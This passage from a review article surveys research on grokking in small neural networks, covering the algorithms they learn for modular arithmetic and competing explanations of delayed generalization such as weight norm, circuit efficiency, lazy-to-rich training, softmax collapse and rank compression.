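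*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) credits Wu and colleagues with reconciling the two descriptions in 2025. Jeong's team also showed that the table alone is enough to calculate, before training starts, what an S5 network's embeddings will move toward. Each reordering corresponds to one of 120 dimensions, and the embeddings need only a particular 16-dimensional part of that space. Two such parts are possible, and the main network that Chughtai's team took apart used one of them plus one further dimension. In ordinary runs, the embeddings moved toward this part long before validation accuracy rose, so the gradual change that Nanda saw in modular addition also occurs in S5. Unlike Nanda's measures, this one doesn't require a finished network.

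### A common strategy, and arithmetic in language models

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out one strategy. They compare this strategy to the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result about identifying a number from its remainders. For example, only one number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 meets both.

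A prime such as 113 can't be split up like this, so the networks use an approximate version. Each neuron responds to a band of answers that lie close together on its own circle. Neurons at other frequencies respond to different bands, and the right answer is the one where the bands overlap. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so each tenfold increase in the modulus adds about the same number of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention. They also see their result as consistent with Stander's, because the bands are a looser kind of coset.

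This explains why such different networks keep learning waves. Even an unusual training method, tested in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), produced wave-shaped weights on modular addition. But the common strategy is more abstract than the algorithms that use it. The clock algorithm multiplies its inputs and the pizza algorithm averages them, and this difference still matters for predicting where a particular network will make mistakes.

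Nanda hoped his algorithm would be relevant to how language models add, and in 2022 he suggested that others look for it in those models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that language models add using trigonometry. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, but the last digit of the sum does, so 7 + 5 ends in 2. A wave that repeats every ten numbers could therefore help a language model with ordinary sums.

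### Proof of concept or special case

ICLR selected the paper by Nanda and colleagues for an oral presentation in 2023 and listed it in the top 25%. Looking back about a year later, Nanda thought its main contribution was to prove that mechanistic interpretability is possible at all, since it recovered from a trained network an algorithm that nobody had predicted. He had not thought of adding numbers this way until he found the method in the weights. Several later papers built directly on the result, including those on the pizza algorithm and the group S5. The paper received more than 100 citations within a year, though Nanda thought a fair number were there only to show that the field existed.

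In the same review, he wrote that "people often overrate it". His techniques depended on knowing to look for waves, and they are of little use on most real models. Grokking is fragile, since it needs just the right amount of data. He therefore thought it could mislead people about how language models learn, because those models rarely see the same example many times. He also thought that people underestimated how much harder it is to take apart even a one-layer language model, and that little was left to learn from further work on small arithmetic networks.

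The later report of trigonometry in language models weakens one of these reservations, since the algorithm may apply more widely than the methods used to find it. The S5 dispute supports his warning about difficulty. Unlike researchers who study large language models, Stander's team could test every possible input to a small network, on a problem that mathematicians understand completely. The team still needed extensive work to establish why its reading differed from that of Chughtai's team.

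## Competing explanations of the delay, 2022 to 2026

Researchers had worked out how a trained network adds numbers, but not why that method takes so long to replace memorization. Several explanations rely on weight decay, and Power's division run is a useful test of them because it used none. Power and colleagues left it out to emphasize how late generalization can begin.

### Slow-forming representations

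In *Towards Understanding Grokking* (May 2022), Liu, Kitouni and colleagues proposed that the delay is the time the network takes to learn a good arrangement of its embeddings. They studied a simplified network learning ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9. It adds the embeddings of two numbers and passes the total to a decoder, a small network that outputs the answer.

Suppose the embeddings of 6 and 8 add up to the same point as those of 5 and 9. A decoder that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 will then get 5 + 9 right without having seen it. Whenever two training examples have the same answer, training pulls their combined embeddings together. The team modelled this as a process that reduces the average of

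|Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|²

over all such pairs of examples, where Eᵢ is the embedding of the number i, and i + j = m + n. The overall size of the embeddings stays fixed, so they can't all shrink to zero. With enough pairs, the numbers have to settle into an evenly spaced line, and the network can then add any two of them.

The theory predicts that a training set with less than about 40% of the sums will usually leave the arrangement undetermined. Above that threshold, more data should make the line form faster. Trained networks also showed a threshold at about 40%, and their training times followed the predicted trend, though the exact times differed from the predictions. This may explain why training time rose steeply when Power's team used smaller training sets.

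On this account, the delay occurs when the decoder memorizes faster than the embeddings become organized, so restraining the decoder should shorten the delay. In a transformer adding numbers modulo 53, heavy dropout cut the time to generalize to under 1,000 steps and removed the delay. The researchers suggested that grokking is a symptom of badly tuned training settings.

This theory doesn't require weight decay, so the division run doesn't contradict it. But the theory leaves out the details of the decoder, and it can't explain why that run took hundreds of thousands of steps.

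### Weight norm

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), from the same group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offered a more general explanation that October in *Omnigrok*. They focused on the weight norm, which measures the overall size of a network's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). They trained networks with the norm held at different fixed values, then plotted the losses against it.

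Plotted against the weight norm, the training loss is L-shaped. It is high when the weights are too small to fit the data and near zero at every larger norm. The validation loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point in what the researchers call the Goldilocks zone. A network that starts with weights larger than those in the zone soon fits the training set. After that, the training loss has almost no effect on the weights, and only weight decay slowly moves them toward the zone.

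If weight decay γ is the only thing shrinking the weights, the time needed is about

t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ

where w₀ is the starting norm and w_c is the norm at which the network generalizes. Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay. This held across roughly a hundredfold range for a transformer adding numbers modulo 113. Keeping the weight norm small and constant almost eliminated the delay.

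The team also used this explanation to produce grokking on other data. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they used 1,000 training images instead of 60,000 and made the starting weights larger than usual. The network fitted those images quickly and improved on new ones much later. With 1,000 film reviews and starting weights six times the usual size, a network overfitted within 100 steps and began to generalize at around step 1,000. A network predicting a property of molecules also showed a delay when its starting weights were three times the usual size. The review and molecule networks showed no grokking with standard starting weights.

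The team again points to embeddings to explain why arithmetic produces grokking even with ordinary starting weights. A network with disorganized embeddings has to learn nearly every sum separately, which takes larger weights. Once the embeddings are in order, the network needs smaller weights, so the ones that suited the early task are too large.

The division run is a problem for the formula, which gives an infinite delay when weight decay is zero. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark allowed for other, implicit pressures on the weights, and they trained their own molecule network without weight decay. In later experiments, networks grokked while their weight norm rose, so grokking doesn't always require a falling norm. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still calls the causal relationship between weight norm and delayed generalization unclear.

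### Circuit efficiency

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked why weight decay should favor the general solution. Their answer concerns logits, the raw scores a network gives each possible answer before converting them into probabilities. Even after a network gets every training example right, it can lower its loss by making its logits larger, which makes it more confident. Larger logits usually need larger weights, which weight decay opposes.

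In this account, a circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. A memorizing circuit needs larger weights for each additional example and a general circuit does not, so the general circuit is more efficient above some critical dataset size. If the general circuit is also slower to learn, the network memorizes first and then gradually shifts weight to the general circuit.

The team tested the assumption about weight size directly. They trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorized, and others on so much of the table for addition modulo 113 that the general algorithm produced nearly all of their output. To produce logits of a given size, the memorizing networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, but the networks using the general algorithm did not.

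The theory also predicted that grokking could be reversed, an effect the researchers called ungrokking. They trained networks on the whole table until they generalized, then continued training on only a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, validation accuracy collapsed almost to zero, even though the network had seen no new or contradictory examples. As predicted, the collapse came at the same dataset size regardless of the strength of the weight decay, because the strength doesn't change which circuit is more efficient.

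Near the critical dataset size, both circuits might contribute to the network's output, so that it generalizes late and only partially, which is called semi-grokking. The team looked for this in 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples. At least six runs clearly showed it, including one that settled at 83% validation accuracy. This supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory allowed for semi-grokking but did not require it.

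Varma and colleagues cite Power's results in calling the theory's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation. They suggest that gradient descent, the basic method of adjusting weights to reduce loss, may itself mildly favor efficient circuits. That would explain why grokking is slower without weight decay but still sometimes occurs. They did not test this idea, so the theory remains incomplete for the division run, though it is well supported for networks with weight decay.

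### From lazy to rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, set out to explain grokking without weight decay. In lazy training, a network fits its data while its weights barely move from their random starting values. Its output is then approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

where x is the input, w₀ the starting weights and w the current ones. The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) acts as a fixed list of features of the input, and training only decides how much to use each one. In rich training, the features themselves change to suit the task.

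On this account, grokking occurs when a network first fits its training set with poorly suited random features and only later learns better ones. The training set must be large enough for the better features to generalize, but not so large that training and validation loss fall together.

Kumar and colleagues kept the size of the starting weights fixed and controlled laziness by multiplying the network's output by a number α. When α is large, tiny changes in the weights can fit the data, so the features hardly change at first. Raising α lengthened the delay, and lowering it removed the delay, including in the kind of transformer that Nanda's team had studied. Large starting weights also make training lazy, which would explain the *Omnigrok* results.

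Their main counterexample to the earlier theories was a network with one hidden layer, trained on 90% of the addition table modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay. It generalized late, while its weight norm increased.

This removes the main obstacle to explaining the division run, but the small network was trained differently from Power's transformer. The small network used squared-error loss, which penalizes the distance between its outputs and fixed target values. The transformer used cross-entropy loss, which is based on the probability of the right answer, and Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. Kumar and colleagues say that grokking with adaptive optimizers remains poorly understood.

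Later theory has mostly developed this account. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) formally analyses a fast phase that leads to the lazy solution and a slower one that leads to the rich solution, and weight decay triggers or speeds up the change. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simple linear models first, treats grokking as a special case of poor initialization. Shrinking the initial weights or enlarging the target values can put a network in the rich regime from the start.

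### Rounding errors and the softmax

If networks can learn good features without weight decay, why do they so often fail to? Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced many failures to rounding errors in the softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities. For a right answer y with logit z_y, the probability is

e^(z_y) / Σ e^(z_k)

where the sum runs over all possible answers k. Networks usually store numbers with 32 bits, and at that precision, adding anything smaller than about 0.00000012 to 1 leaves exactly 1. Once the right answer's logit is about 16 higher than each of the others, the other terms can vanish from the sum. The computer then gives the right answer a probability of exactly 1 and a loss of exactly 0.

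The researchers call this softmax collapse. The example no longer pushes the network to raise the right answer's score, and if this happens to enough examples, generalization stops. Deliberately switching off that push in another experiment had much the same effect.

Logits grow this large because, once a network has fitted its training set, scaling them all up lowers the loss without changing any answer. Prieto and colleagues call this naive loss minimization. They found that updates soon pointed largely in this direction, so training mostly made the network more confident instead of improving the rule it had learned. This explains the delay, while softmax collapse explains why some networks never generalize. Weight decay helps because it counteracts the scaling.

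They tested each part of the explanation with a separate fix:

- **StableMax** replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly: x + 1 for positive logits and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. Networks trained on 40% of the table for addition modulo 113 then generalized without weight decay, though still late. Their weight norm rose substantially.
- **⊥Grad** ("ortho-grad") removes the part of each update that points along the current weights, so training can't lower the loss just by scaling them up. Networks generalized without the initial period of overfitting, in one case reaching 100% validation accuracy within 400 steps.

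Under this account, Power's division network may have succeeded for either of two reasons. First, it trained on half the table, and a larger training set is harder to overfit, which delays collapse. In Prieto's simple networks trained without weight decay, larger training sets allowed some generalization before collapse stopped it. Second, sudden instabilities in training with adaptive optimizers, known as slingshots, might prevent a full collapse. Prieto and colleagues offer the slingshot explanation only as a belief, and neither reason has been shown to explain the original run.

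The lazy-to-rich and numerical accounts are largely compatible. Squared-error loss rises when logits overshoot their targets, so training did not push Kumar's network to keep scaling them up. The change in features can explain why generalization comes late, while the softmax explains why a network may get stuck before generalizing. Together the accounts are still incomplete, because Prieto's team found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize in the same squared-error settings without weight decay.

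### Networks that correct wrong answers

The wrong-answer experiments also bear on whether a network keeps what it has memorized after it learns the rule. In Power's runs, networks fitted every wrong answer in the training set, and many still generalized. Doshi, Das and colleagues found in *To Grok or Not to Grok* (2023) that networks could later discard the wrong answers.

They trained networks on half the addition table modulo 97, with 35% of the training answers replaced at random. Without weight decay, the networks learned both the rule and the wrong answers, much as Power's had. With strong weight decay, validation accuracy reached 100% while training accuracy ended near 65%, because the networks gave the correct answers to the corrupted examples and these were counted as mistakes.

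Unlike Power's, Doshi's main networks had a single hidden layer of 500 neurons that squared their inputs, and they used squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy. Their weight decay was also far stronger, shrinking weights by 5% or 15% per step in the settings that produced partial or full correction, compared with 0.1% in most of Power's experiments. The simpler design can't fully explain the correction, because Doshi's team also saw it in one-layer transformers, where weight decay was essential for removing all the wrong answers.

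The two results may also conflict less than they seem to. Power's paper reports that every run reached 100% training accuracy "at some point", so accuracy could have fallen later. Doshi's networks also went through a stage of high training and validation accuracy before unlearning the wrong answers.

Doshi and colleagues could identify the neurons responsible for memorization in networks that had learned both the rule and the wrong answers. Some neurons had the wave-shaped weights of the general algorithm and others did not. Removing those with the least wave-like weights reduced accuracy on the corrupted examples but left validation accuracy high. This fits the efficiency account, in which memorized exceptions require too much weight to persist under strong weight decay.

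### Rank compression

Several researchers have noticed that a network's weight matrices become simpler around the time it generalizes. A matrix's effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions that carry most of its strength, and a fall in this number is called rank compression. If compression caused generalization, forcing compression early should make the network generalize sooner.

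In October 2026, Mehendale and Chopra's *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* tested this with one-layer transformers adding numbers modulo 97. All 29 networks that generalized had fitted their training sets within 250 steps, but they reached 95% validation accuracy anywhere from step 6,500 to step 21,000. However late a network reached 95%, the matrix leading into its neurons compressed most steeply about 900 steps afterward. The compression had usually begun before the network reached 95%, though only after validation accuracy had started to rise.

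Mehendale and Chopra then limited the rank of individual matrices from the start of training. Capping the embedding matrix stopped 15 of 20 runs from generalizing, although a finished network needs only about eight directions in that matrix. Capping the matrix leading into the neurons did not make networks generalize sooner on average. They conclude that compression is a signature of grokking rather than its cause.

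This is good evidence against the simplest causal claim, but the individual results are noisy. With only five runs at each setting, four networks generalized when the embedding had 24 directions, but only one did with 32. A cap throughout training may also make a solution harder to find in ways that gradual pressure would not. The team did try a gentler penalty on rank in a simpler network, which delayed generalization from about step 12,700 to 16,200.

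That simpler network, which used squared-error loss, also generalized without weight decay. Increasing weight decay from 0 to 0.1 barely changed when it generalized, which fits Prieto's view that weight decay matters less when scaling up the logits doesn't lower the loss.

Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, warned in July that measurements taken at the moment of generalization can mislead. In simple networks learning modular arithmetic, the embedding's effective rank was three to five times its final value at that moment and took at least another 10,000 steps to settle. This lag isn't comparable with Mehendale and Chopra's 900 steps, because Truong timed the end of compression in the embedding, while they timed when compression was steepest in another matrix.

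The lag also depends on the network's design. Truong added layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a network, to a transformer and changed nothing else. The share of compression complete by the time of generalization fell from 87% to 25%. A researcher who compared the two networks at the point of generalization could mistake a difference in timing for a difference in what they eventually learn.

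Truong cites work by Prakash and Martin on "anti-grokking", in which the validation accuracy of a network that has generalized can fall back to chance after much longer training, while its training accuracy stays perfect.

### Beyond modular arithmetic

Belkin has cautioned about how much modular arithmetic can show about other tasks. The experiments on images, reviews and molecules partly address that concern by showing that delayed generalization isn't confined to arithmetic. But the researchers had to use small datasets and unusually large starting weights to produce it. Kumar's conditions suggest why it is rare in ordinary training, where engineers usually have more data and choose starting weights that let useful features form early.

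Other work suggests that grokking is broader in some respects. Prieto and colleagues cite a 2024 study, co-written by Belkin, showing that grokking on modular arithmetic also occurs in models that are not neural networks. They also cite Humayun and colleagues, who found that many networks' resistance to inputs altered to fool them improves in a similar late transition. This is a looser use of "grokking", which usually refers to a late improvement in ordinary validation accuracy.

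The evidence is less direct for language models. In 2022, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark saw no clear sign of grokking in large ones. They suggested that language might have no single tidy representation to discover, and that after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, a model does not have to learn its representations from scratch for each new task. Later studies have applied the idea to particular abilities, including copying text (2024) and multi-step real-world reasoning (2025).

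Varma's theory gives another reason not to expect one dramatic jump. A language model needs many circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and they probably differ widely in efficiency and speed of learning. Some could replace memorization late without visibly changing the model's overall loss.

The numerical findings may apply more readily to large language models, because these also use the softmax and are often trained at reduced precision. Prieto and colleagues cite separate research that found weight decay helps prevent rounding problems in such training too.
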